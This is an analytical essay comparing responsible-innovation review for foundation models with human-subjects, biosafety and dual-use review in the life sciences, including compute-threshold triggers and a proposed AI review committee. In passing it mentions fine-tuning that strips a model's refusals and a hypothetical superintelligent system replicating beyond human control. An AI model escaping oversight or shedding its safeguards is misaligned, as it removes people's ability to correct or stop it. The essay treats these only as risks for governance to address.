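# Responsible Research and Innovation Protocols for Foundation Models, Compared with Institutional Review in Other Sciences

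## Responsible research and innovation, and the review systems of other sciences

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is an approach to governing science and technology while the work can still change. Researchers who follow it try to anticipate the effects of their work, involve the people it will affect, question their own purposes, and change course in response to what they learn. European research policy took up the idea around 2010. More recently, government advisers and scholars have applied it to foundation models, the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT.

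Other sciences have older and stricter review systems that serve some of the same purposes. A hospital needs approval from an ethics committee before it tries a new drug on patients, and a university laboratory needs approval from a biosafety committee before it engineers a virus. A company can generally train a new AI model without outside approval. How much of the older systems would suit AI depends on what they were designed to do and on how AI models are developed.

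### Foundation models and the stages of building one

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They defined it as any model that learns from broad data and that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished on its own, but much else depends on it.

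Foundation models are awkward to review because others may adapt them to uses no one has thought of, whereas an ethics committee reviewing a drug trial knows what the drug is for. Bommasani and colleagues concede that the social effects of such a model are harder to reason about than those of a particular system with particular users. A flaw in the model also passes to every product that developers build on it. Some abilities are unplanned as well. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could pick up a new task from a description in the prompt, which its developers had neither trained it to do nor expected.

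The term has since entered law. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), California's SB 53 uses nearly the same definition. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

A model goes through six stages on its way from idea to daily use:

1. Proposal: a team decides what to build, for what purpose and with how much computing power.
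2. Data: developers and data workers collect, clean and filter the text, images or other material from which the model will learn.
3. Training: in pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months and produce a general "base model". In post-training, developers refine it with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers.
4. Testing: developers measure what the model can do, where it fails and whether it could help someone cause harm.
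5. Release: developers combine the model with filters, tools and an interface, and open it to their own staff, to customers or to the public. Some publish the trained parameters (the "weights") for anyone to download, and cannot recall them afterwards.
6. Use: people put the model to work, while its developers monitor problems and issue updates.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, starts its own list of development stages at data collection and includes testing in the training stage. Reviewers should treat the proposal as a separate stage, because a project is easiest to stop then. In practice, developers also don't always follow the stages in order. They go back and forth between training and testing until the model meets its specification, and a company that adapts another developer's model joins after others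 have made the early decisions.

Bommasani and colleagues point out that building a model and deploying it are separate decisions, because a team may build one purely for research. They would put warning labels on research models and test deployed ones much more strictly. The line between research and deployment has become harder to draw because companies now use some models only internally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public knows especially little about these models.

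### Where RRI came from and what it adds to obeying the law

In 2011, René von Schomberg, an official at the European Commission, gave the best-known definition of responsible research and innovation (RRI). He described it as a transparent, interactive process in which innovators and the rest of society respond to one another and consider together whether an innovation, and the process that produced it, is ethically acceptable, sustainable and desirable for society. He had products headed for market in mind, and his definition gives working researchers little practical guidance.

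Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) wrote *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* for researchers and their funders. They designed the framework for the UK Research Councils, the public bodies that fund much of British university science, and developed it partly through SPICE, a project in geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate). SPICE's funders made a planned field test wait at a stage gate, a point where a project stops until it has met named conditions. The framework has four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness.

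These practices supplement the law. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs workshops on responsible AI for public-sector teams. DSIT's *The Model for Responsible Innovation* (2024) calls legal compliance necessary but not sufficient for trust in AI. Data protection and equality law set minimum requirements, and the workshops cover good practice beyond them.

The usual argument for doing more than the rules require is that regulation comes late. Regulators want evidence of harm before they write a rule, and that evidence comes from use. By the time enough people have used a technology, firms and customers depend on it and changing it is expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in 1980. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) presents RRI as a corrective to such backward-looking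 regulation. In the case of copyright, developers had gathered the text and trained their models on it well before courts began to rule on whether they were allowed to. But acting early also has risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that moves too soon may impose rules that are ineffective or harmful, while one that waits for proof leaves people exposed.

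The timing argument is weaker than it first seems. Some laws do act in advance, such as those requiring a drug company to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. A team trying to anticipate harm also faces much the same uncertainty as a regulator. Its advantage is that it controls the project, so it can change the training data or drop a feature in days, while a legislature may need years to act.

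RRI also reviews a project's purpose, whereas a risk assessment takes the purpose as given and examines how to pursue it safely. In *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues argue that people should reflect on the purposes of science and innovation as well as on the products. If a company plans a companion chatbot, for example, a risk assessment would check that the chatbot does not encourage self-harm. A review of purposes would consider whether anyone should build a product whose success depends on users growing attached to it. Companion apps already have tens of millions of users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a small share of them show signs of greater loneliness and less social contact.

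Many people who favour review would not go this far. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) proposes a committee that would answer narrow questions about the risk of harm from particular projects and stay out of disputes about the overall value of AI research. Under the US rules on human subjects, committees likewise should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. There is good reason for this restraint, because a handful of committee members can judge whether a consent form is honest, but nobody chose them to decide which technologies society should have. RRI responds by bringing more people into the discussion, which makes the outcome more legitimate but does not settle who decides when they disagree.

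### The four dimensions in model development

Anticipation means asking early what might happen, including what nobody intends. For a model, much of the opportunity to act on the answers comes when the team prepares the training data. A team that foresees users asking for help with a dangerous pathogen can filter out the relevant passages before the model learns from them. Once the model has learned from them, the team has to rely on teaching it to refuse.

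Inclusion means involving people from outside the project, especially those whom the results will affect. In post-training, developers commonly reward a model for answers that human raters prefer. A team that took inclusion seriously would ask whether its raters resemble the model's future users, and would let some of those users help write the raters' instructions.

Reflexivity, the habit of questioning one's own assumptions and aims, is harder to organise. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), a study of responsible AI practitioners, distinguishes reflection within a professional framework from reflection on the framework itself. An engineer does the first when checking whether a benchmark is accurate, and the second when asking whether benchmark scores should determine whether a model is released.

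Google has tried to get its engineers to do this. In *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 70 workshops that their group ran for Google teams between 2019 and 2025, with about 1,000 participants. Over one or two days, each team worked through a story about the future of its own technology, with members playing users, regulators or attackers. The team then drafted commitments for its ordinary planning documents. Facilitators invited teams to ask whether they were solving the right problem and whether they should abandon some of their aims. It is unclear whether any team did abandon an aim. Lange and colleagues had no formal measure of outcomes and did not systematically collect follow-up data. Every team had volunteered, so the results don't cover teams that were unwilling to take part.

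Responsiveness is the ability to change the plan based on what is learned from the other work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers could not rule out in 2025 that their new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. They added safeguards, which are measures that make harm less likely or less severe, before releasing the models.

### A company and an academic group

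The Research Councils could get researchers to adopt RRI because they controlled funding. Funders still have this influence in universities. Hartman, Ong and colleagues (2025) note in *Position*, a paper on how to do applied AI research responsibly, that funders increasingly require researchers to work across disciplines and with the people their research concerns. Companies get their money from investors and customers, who rarely set such terms. A company that practises RRI does so because its managers want to or because a law or a large buyer requires it.

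The two settings also differ in scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few academic groups can afford that, so most adapt, test or study models that companies have built. By the time such a group writes a proposal, the company has already chosen the model's purpose and training data, so the group can review little beyond its own use of the model.

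Secrecy especially limits inclusion, because people outside a project cannot help shape it if they do not know it exists. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their data, methods and plans private. Academics routinely publish their work, which makes outside scrutiny easier but can also spread dangerous findings.

Responsible innovation also takes time, which some teams lack. A practitioner in *Beyond the principle-practice gap* attributed the team's fieldwork and repeated redesign to the "luxury of time because we are in a research institute", but others in the study did not have that time. Lange and colleagues chose short workshops at Google partly because placing a researcher inside a team for weeks or months, as some university programmes do, may be impractical in a company. However, a company usually keeps control of its product after release and can continue to change it, whereas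 academic projects end. Another practitioner in *Beyond the principle-practice gap* regretted not having found a customer to keep the team's tools going after the programme finished, and wondered how anyone would find out whether the tools had done good or harm.

### The call for RRI protocols

The suggestion that foundation models need their own RRI protocols goes back to an April 2023 briefing note, the AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity*. The Council was a group of outside experts who advised the British government. Its main concern was national capability, because a few large companies led the field and Britain risked falling too far behind to catch up. It listed seven things that national policy should deliver, including embedding responsible research and innovation in the development of foundation models through standards, protocols and best practice.

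According to a single line in an annex, those protocols should include the co-design of research challenges with affected communities, consideration of dual-use risks and unintended consequences, and protocols for release. The AI Council wrote far more about testing. It proposed a national "proving ground" modelled on the US aeronautics committee founded in 1915, which tested aircraft that others had built. The government set up a body to test other developers' models, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, but the protocols for research practice were not developed beyond an outline.

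Biologists had argued for years about how to oversee "dual-use" work, which can serve both good and harmful ends, before the term was borrowed for AI. Biology and medicine together offer three working systems of review, each prompted by a particular fear.

### Three systems of review

Human-subjects review is meant to protect the people researchers experiment on. After the Second World War, judges at Nuremberg tried Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners and drew up a code whose first point is that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964, and later editions require researchers to submit their plans to an independent committee before a study begins. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher described published medical studies in which researchers had put patients at undue risk, often without telling them.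 The Tuskegee study, which became public in 1972, did the most to change US law. Government researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, had watched syphilis run its course in poor Black men for 40 years while withholding treatment from them.

A national commission answered with the Belmont Report of 1978, which sets out three principles. Respect for persons means that people decide for themselves whether to take part, and that those less able to decide get extra protection. Beneficence means keeping risks low and ensuring that the expected benefits justify them. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so researchers may not pick subjects simply because they are poor or easy to reach. US agencies turned these principles into a shared regulation, the Common Rule, in 1991. It requires researchers whose work a participating federal agency conducts or funds to get approval from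 an institutional review board (IRB). Similar rules cover trials of drugs and medical devices, regardless of who pays for them. By Jordan's count, there were 11,913 registered IRBs in September 2019.

Biosafety committees guard against accidents that could harm many people who never agreed to take part in the research. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some feared they might create something harmful and let it escape. In 1974 leading researchers called for a voluntary pause. After they met at Asilomar, California, in 1975, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that assigned local review to institutional biosafety committees (IBCs). An IBC assesses the hazard of an experiment and makes sure the laboratory's containment matches it. Any institution that takes NIH money for this kind of research must follow the guidelines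 in all such work, including experiments funded by others. Jordan counted 1,362 IBCs in 2019.

Dual-use oversight deals with what other people might do with the results of research. An experiment can be safe in the laboratory and still produce results that someone could use to make a disease spread more easily. The US government's 2012 policy defined dual-use research of concern (DURC) as life-science research that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that could be directly misused, with serious consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. It listed kinds of experiments that call for review, such as making a pathogen resistant to treatment or widening the range of species it infects. The policy applied to federal agencies at first and, from 2015, also to the institutions they fund. The government has since revised it.

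A foundation model can raise all three worries, because people rate its answers and try out early versions, it may behave in ways its makers did not intend, and outsiders may misuse its abilities. Jordan considers the biosafety committee the best template for AI, because biologists designed it for a science whose dangers they did not yet understand, and because it matches its scrutiny to the level of risk. But most of these rules get their force from public funding, and most frontier models are privately funded. A company could set up its own version of an IBC and still be free to ignore it.

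### Whether RRI is too vague to use

The most common complaint about RRI is that its requirements are unclear. Owen and colleagues, who include all three developers of the four-dimension framework, write that responsible innovation "lacks definition and clarity" in concept and in practice. Telling a project manager that the team should be more reflexive does not explain what to do differently. Two companies could behave in opposite ways and both claim to comply. The newer label "responsible AI" does not solve this problem. Hartman and colleagues object that it has no stable definition and does not specify who is responsible, for what, and to whom.

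The researchers who proposed the framework reply that it has to stay flexible. When a technology is new, nobody knows which of its effects will matter, and a fixed checklist would point reviewers towards the harms of the last technology. This is persuasive as far as it concerns what reviewers should look for. A list of risks written for GPT-3 in 2020 would have left out much of what worries people about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with little supervision.

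Responsible research and innovation (RRI) could have a precise procedure even though no one knows how the science will turn out. The Belmont principles are hardly more precise than RRI's four dimensions, and a committee cannot tell from "justice" alone which study to reject. The Common Rule made the principles usable by specifying who must submit a plan, when and to whom, and what happens if the committee rejects it. RRI has never had such rules, apart from the conditions that some funders attach to their grants, so a company can hold a thorough workshop on the purpose of its next model and then start training it unchanged.

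## Deciding which projects need review

Under the rules for human subjects, biosafety and dual-use biology, whether a project needs review depends on what the researcher plans to do, and usually also on who is paying. Under AI laws, it depends mainly on how much computing power a developer uses for training and how much money the developer earns.

### Human subjects

The Common Rule applies only to work that meets its definitions of both "research" and "human subject". It defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Work can meet this definition whatever the organisation calls it. Michigan State University's *Defining Research with Human Subjects* notes that a service programme can include research. The rule explicitly excludes a few activities, including journalism, public health surveillance and criminal investigations.

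A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher collects information or biological samples by interacting or intervening with them. Someone the researcher never meets also counts if the researcher uses private information or samples that can identify them.

Whether a project counts as research often depends on the word "generalizable", which the rule does not define. Each IRB decides how to define it, according to *Key Definitions*, a guide from the University of Texas at Tyler. Suppose a university team pays 200 people to argue with a chatbot, measures whether their political views shift, and plans to publish the result. That is research on human subjects. If the team only gives the chatbot a mathematics exam, the study has no human subjects. A company that runs the persuasion experiment to choose between two versions of its product can argue that it wants to learn only about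 that product, and so is not seeking generalizable knowledge.

Covered research then falls into one of three tiers:

- **Exempt.** The rule lists eight categories. They include anonymous surveys of adults, brief and harmless behavioural experiments with adults who agree to them, and some reuse of existing data. The federal office that oversees the rule advises institutions not to let investigators exempt themselves, so a university usually wants at least a short form. For some exempt studies an IRB member also checks the privacy protections.
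- **Expedited.** The study must appear on a federal list of eligible procedures and carry no more than "minimal risk", which means harm or discomfort no likelier or greater than in daily life or a routine examination. The IRB's chair or an experienced member reviews it alone. That reviewer can approve the study or ask for changes, but only the full board can reject it.
- **Full board.** Everything else goes to a meeting of the whole committee.

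Most AI studies that involve people would probably fall into the exempt or expedited tiers, because they consist of conversations and questionnaires. The persuasion experiment might not, if the researchers hid its purpose or recruited people in distress.

### Biosafety

The NIH Guidelines cover work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, which are DNA or RNA that someone has spliced together or made chemically. The current version, which the NIH (2024) issued in April of that year, sorts experiments into six categories named after sections of the text:

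| Section | What has to happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | The NIH director and the IBC approve the experiment in advance | Giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need to control it, when it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally |
| III-B | The NIH's science policy office and the IBC approve it in advance | Cloning the gene for botulinum toxin |
| III-C | The IBC and any other responsible regulators approve it in advance | Putting engineered genes into a human volunteer |
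| III-D | The IBC approves it in advance | Inserting a gene into a bacterium that causes human disease |
| III-E | The researcher notifies the IBC on starting | Building a molecule with no more than two-thirds of the genome of an animal virus |
| III-F | Nothing: the experiment is exempt | Making a short DNA strand that cannot copy itself |

At the highest level of review, the NIH must also publish the proposal and give the public at least 15 days to comment. At the lowest level, a strand is exempt only if it cannot replicate in any living cell, is not designed to insert itself into DNA, and does not produce a highly lethal toxin, according to Middle Tennessee State University's summary, *Experiments that are Exempt under NIH Guidelines* (2026).

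When an experiment fits several categories, III-A, III-B and III-C override the others. But an experiment that fits both III-F and III-D is exempt. The drafters thus kept exemptions from cancelling the most serious reviews, while sparing the committee from reviewing routine work.

The ladder has a large gap because it covers only work that uses a particular technique. A laboratory that grows an unmodified dangerous virus has not made any recombinant DNA, so the guidelines don't require IBC review, although other rules may apply. In August 2026 the NIH proposed to close this gap. The draft policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover biomedical laboratory research that may endanger human health and involves natural pathogens, genetically modified organisms other than plants, or toxins. According to an NIH comparison table (2026), the draft would also relax the rules by letting one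 or a few IBC members approve several low-risk classes of experiment. The current guidelines forbid approval by so few members.

The draft, which the NIH has not yet adopted, also treats ignorance as a reason for more review. CITI Program's *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy* (2026), a summary by a research-ethics training provider, describes a top tier that includes some work on new agents that do not yet have a risk group or containment level. Such work would need approval from both the NIH and the IBC. AI developers could easily copy this rule by sending any new kind of model that lacks good tests to the most demanding review until someone has built the tests.

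### Dual-use biology

Under the 2012 policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC), a project needed review if it used one of 15 listed agents, such as the Ebola virus, and might produce one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. A researcher could check a project against the lists in minutes. But the policy did not require review of work that made an unlisted virus spread more easily.

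A new policy in May 2024 widened the lists and added a category. Category 1 covered experiments that involved an agent from a much longer list and might produce one of nine outcomes. Category 2 covered work that might create or enhance a pathogen able to cause a pandemic, even if the original pathogen was not listed. COGR, an association of US research institutions, told its members that Category 2 projects would also need approval from a committee at the Department of Health and Human Services.

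The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The order also gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but the replacement took more than 14 months.

The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, drops the list of agents and keeps a list of seven outcomes, including resistance to treatment, a wider range of hosts and the revival of an extinct pathogen. Federal agencies may not fund work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. Work that only might lead to such a result is called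 "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and a single national review body must examine it before an agency funds it.

The drafters call this a move from a list-based to a risk-based approach. Whether a project needs review now depends largely on the word "potential", which they define as covering outcomes that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not those that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Two virologists could reasonably disagree about whether the same experiment meets that definition, whereas the old list of agents rarely left room for such disagreement.

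The new system was not yet running in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from July, kept all work already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the NIH set its own requirements. Agencies had until 17 November to publish guidance. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed no NIH guidance on this policy, and the flagged projects remained paused. A researcher planning such a study could therefore check it against the definition but had no working way to get it approved.

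### Triggers for AI

No AI law has a tiered system like the NIH's. The main trigger is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include its test results and number of business users. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for deciding whether a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose at all.

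California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A frontier developer counts as "large", and has more duties, if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 used a threshold of $100 million in compute spending instead of the revenue threshold.

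Funders use a different trigger, the grant application. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, asks applicants whether their project will develop or use AI. If so, they must address the ethical issues in their proposal. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI has made some of its grants conditional on an ethics review since 2020. These requirements cover projects too small for any compute threshold, but only if the researchers apply for funding.

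Compute is a practical trigger for review because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, and auditors can check the figure against hardware records. Companies' own capability thresholds, the levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, can only be checked later because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists.

A common estimate for the compute of a training run is

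compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text or other data it learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Some large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula includes only these "active" parameters.

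Training a small language model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 operations. For a frontier model with 1 trillion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26. A hypothetical biological model with 500 million parameters, trained by a university group on 300 billion tokens of viral protein sequences, would need 9 × 10^20.

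| Trigger | Small language model | Frontier model | Biological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guideline for general-purpose models: 10^23 | No | Yes | No |
| EU presumption of systemic risk: above 10^25 | No | Yes | No |
| California and New York, frontier model: above 10^26 | No | Yes | No |
| California and New York, large developer: revenue above $500 million | Does not apply | Depends on the developer | Does not apply |

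The first two results in the table are close to the thresholds. The small language model falls 1.6 × 10^22 operations short of the EU's guideline. Under the AI Act's recitals, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data count towards the total, so a lot of either could push the model over. If the frontier developer used 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, the estimate would fall to 9.6 × 10^25, just below the line in both states, though the shorter run would not make the model harmless.

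The biological model falls below every compute threshold by a factor of more than 100, yet it may be the one that most needs a biologist's attention. If it can predict which mutations let a virus evade immunity, it could help vaccine designers, but also someone pursuing one of the seven outcomes in the 2026 US policy. Changing the compute thresholds would not solve this. The AI Act's rules cover *general-purpose* models and California's cover foundation models, so a specialised model could fall outside both at any size. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but this model would have been far below it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

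Biology's own rules don't cover the model either. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The policy applies once a researcher proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the administration chose to have an interagency group monitor AI in biology and did not bar funding for it. There are sensible reasons for this, since a model cannot infect anyone by itself and most biological models are useful. But the group that built the model could publish its weights without any mandatory review, and someone who later builds a virus from its output may not be working in a federally funded laboratory.

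### What escapes review

**Privately funded research.** Because the Common Rule is tied to federal funding, a start-up that tests an AI companion on volunteers at its own expense may not need IRB review, unless the product is a medical device or a state law applies.

The biosafety and dual-use rules go somewhat further and cover privately funded work at institutions that also take federal money. Under the 2026 dual-use policy, institutions with federal life-science funding must check all their life-science research and report dangerous projects that others fund. The policy only "strongly" encourages institutions without such funding to adopt equivalent oversight, with a warning that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for future grants. Its drafters concede that stopping privately funded work altogether would require new legislation.

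AI laws apply to private companies regardless of who funds the research, so they cover the organisations that biology's rules tend to miss. But because of the revenue test, a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing is not a "large" developer in California or New York, however powerful its model.

Fine-tuning can change what a model does with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. Someone who downloads the frontier model above and trains it on another billion tokens of specialised text uses about 6 × 10^21 operations, or one 20,000th of the original run. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes responsible as its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, which here is 4 × 10^25 operations. California counts fine-tuning towards a model's total, but a "frontier developer"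 must itself have used, or plan to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, so the downloader does not qualify.

The one-third threshold is reasonable for deciding who should write the documentation for a whole model, but it is a poor test of danger, because training on a billion well-chosen tokens could be enough to remove a model's refusals or teach it virology. An institution that wants to identify such projects has to ask about their purpose and data.

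Companies constantly test changes on their users. Under the Common Rule, such a test may not count as research, because its aim is to improve a product. The AI Act, by contrast, excludes models developed solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a model reaches the market, so under that law a company is better off calling its work research. A project in development can therefore fall outside both, as research under the AI Act and product improvement under the Common Rule.

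The AI Act's recitals exclude some models that a company uses only for internal processes, provided that the models don't affect people's rights and aren't essential to what the company sells. Training triggers California's requirements, so they cover a developer even if it never releases the model. California's approach is better for the most capable systems, because companies may use them internally for months.

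### Wide and narrow triggers

A review trigger that is too broad wastes time and can stop useful work, and critics say the 2026 dual-use policy has this problem. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears among infectious disease specialists that restricting carefully regulated research will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. For example, a virologist may want to test the mutations that would let a bird flu virus spread among people to learn whether it is close to doing so, and those experiments look much like the ones the policy forbids.

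A trigger that is too narrow misses dangerous projects, usually because it relies on an outdated list. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy's case-by-case review of borderline work because no set of lists can cover everything biologists may come up with. Compute thresholds also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training, and a fixed number gradually lets more capable models through. Lawmakers foresaw this, so the European Commission can amend the EU threshold, and a California agency must recommend updates every year.

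Researchers complain about pointless reviews, but a project that should have been reviewed and wasn't goes unnoticed unless something goes wrong. Institutions that respond only to complaints will therefore tend to narrow their criteria for requiring review over time.

Human-subjects review and the NIH's draft both cover a wide range of projects but limit the burden by keeping the first check short. Many researchers fill in a form, few projects go to a full committee, and a reviewer who is unsure can send a project up a tier. An AI company or university could do the same with a one-page form for every project that trains or modifies a model. Besides estimating compute, researchers would answer whether the data includes pathogen sequences or software exploits, whether the work removes safeguards, whether it involves human participants, and whether the model is of a kind that nobody has tested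 before. Any "yes" would send the project to a reviewer outside the team.

Such a form depends on honest answers from people who would rather not delay their work. The 2026 dual-use policy has the same weakness because it relies on lead researchers to declare in writing whether their own proposals are dangerous. To discourage them from answering "no" for convenience, the policy lets the national review body audit up to 25% of "no" declarations each year, and an institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years if one is deliberately false.

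## Choosing the reviewers and their powers

A review committee needs members who understand the work and members who gain nothing from it. It also needs a rule for members with a stake in a project, the power to stop the project, and somewhere to send a case it can't settle. US federal rules have required most of this of university committees for decades. AI companies have plenty of expertise, but their reviewers mostly advise the executives who make the decisions.

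### Membership and vetoes in universities

An IRB must have at least five members with varied backgrounds. At least one must be a scientist, one must come from outside science, and one must have no other tie to the institution. An IBC also needs at least five members, but two must be unaffiliated and represent the health and environmental interests of the surrounding community. The extra outsider makes sense because a laboratory's neighbours, unlike people in a drug trial, have not signed a consent form. An IBC also needs a biosafety officer if the institution works on a large scale or with the more dangerous pathogens.

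Outsiders are a minority on both committees, so insiders can outvote them. Outsiders influence decisions mainly by attending meetings, where researchers have to explain a study to someone who doesn't share their assumptions. An IRB can't hold a full-board vote unless a non-scientist is present.

The two systems have similar rules on conflicts of interest. A member with a stake in a project may answer the committee's questions about it but may not take part in the decision. This covers a professor whose own study comes up for review, but not the university's interest in the grant that pays for the study.

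The IRB can approve a study, demand changes or reject it. It can also suspend a study that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. University officials may stop a study that the IRB has approved, but they may not approve one that it has rejected. This rule probably protects the IRB's independence more than the outside member does, because a dean who wants a study to go ahead has to persuade the committee.

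An IBC's veto is narrower because it covers only the categories of experiment that need its advance approval. If an experiment also needs NIH approval, either body can block it.

The committees that review animal research, of which the United States had 1,152 in 2019, draw on a different kind of expert, the veterinarian. According to Jordan, veterinarians gained more seats and power on these committees over time and used them to improve the animals' living conditions and pain relief. Veterinarians are useful there because they know the animals well but aren't the ones who want the experiment done. Few people in AI are in that position, because those who understand a frontier model best usually built it.

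### The national committee on recombinant DNA

Biosafety used to have a further level of review. The NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in 1974, when biologists were arguing about whether gene splicing was safe. In its last years it had 15 members and held public hearings on projects that a local committee or the NIH thought needed more scrutiny for scientific, ethical, legal or community reasons.

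A local committee might see a very unusual experiment once in a decade. The RAC reviewed such cases from the whole country and discussed them in public, so its members gained experience and others could read their reasoning. When gene therapy began, the RAC reviewed every proposed trial. But gene therapy became more routine, and the Food and Drug Administration was already reviewing the same trials. In April 2019 the NIH ended the RAC's review of individual trials and turned it into the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC), with the broader task of advising on the science, safety and ethics of emerging biotechnologies.

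The NIH had a good case for ending the duplication, but doing so removed a standing public forum for future experiments that nobody knows how to judge. The national review body in the 2026 dual-use policy would restore central review of individual projects, though only for potentially dangerous gain-of-function work.

### Jordan's committee for AI research

Sara Jordan, then at Virginia Tech, wrote the 2019 proposal because many people had called for AI review boards and hardly anyone had explained how to set one up. Jordan borrows from all three kinds of university committee:

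- From IRBs, a short statement of principles like the Belmont Report, a public registry of projects, and a system of "assurances", in which each institution formally commits itself to the rules instead of merely registering its committee.
- From animal research committees, experts in how AI systems are built and used, with real power over decisions.
- From IBCs, the basic structure: defined categories of research, graded safety levels, a national committee above the local ones, a check for dual-use risks, and a named official who answers for the institution.

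The IBC is the main model partly because it has a graded scale of risk. IRBs have no detailed equivalent, and different boards can make very different demands of similar studies. Biologists sort agents into four risk groups according to how severe the harm would be and whether anyone can prevent or treat it. Jordan applies the same logic to AI:

- **Group 1** poses no threat to the welfare or decision-making of people or animals. The example is a game that adapts to its player.
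- **Group 2** could interfere with them to a limited degree if nobody takes preventive or corrective steps in time. Examples are autocorrect that weakens its users' grammar, and diagnostic software that leaves doctors less able to manage without it.
- **Group 3** could interfere significantly, including with people's sense of who they are. Developers should build countermeasures alongside the system. The example is an AI that forms emotional bonds, like the robot child in the film *A.I.*
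- **Group 4** could do irreparable damage, and countermeasures are a distant prospect. The example is a superintelligent system that replicates itself beyond human control.

A parallel scale for autonomous machines runs from robot vacuum cleaners to fully autonomous humanoid robots.

A project's group largely determines its level of review. Researchers would notify the local committee of a group 1 project and would need its approval before starting a group 2 project. Projects in groups 3 and 4 would generally also go to the national committee, as would any plan to deploy a system without a reliable way to correct it or shut it down. Classroom demonstrations on isolated systems would be exempt, and so would buying a commercial AI system to study it.

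Each local committee would have at least seven members, including AI designers and programmers and at least one person from outside the institution. One member would represent AI as its abilities grow, as members of some animal committees represent the animals. Applicants would describe the system, its risks and benefits, its network access and security, any industry ties, and their plans for sharing the results, and would declare any dual use. Jordan wants Congress to authorise the national committee explicitly, and would prefer that committee, rather than the local ones, to handle weapons and defence projects.

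The registry would be modeled on clinical trial registries, which publicly list where a study is taking place, how long it will last and who is paying. Jordan argues that this need not expose companies' trade secrets, since drug companies register their trials and still protect their commercial interests. The comparison is somewhat imperfect, because AI developers often rely on keeping their methods secret, whereas drug companies can usually patent their molecules. Still, an entry that gave only a project's location, length and funding would reveal little about how a model works.

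Parts of the proposal are out of date. The risk groups suit systems with one main use, but one foundation model can correct spelling, suggest a diagnosis and act as a companion, which puts it in groups 2 and 3 at once. The groups also focus on dependence and loss of control, so the dual-use declaration would have to cover a model that can teach someone to make a virus, but Jordan's examples of dual use are surveillance and military technology. A committee that adopted the scheme today would need to add misuse to the scale and classify each model by its most dangerous plausible use.

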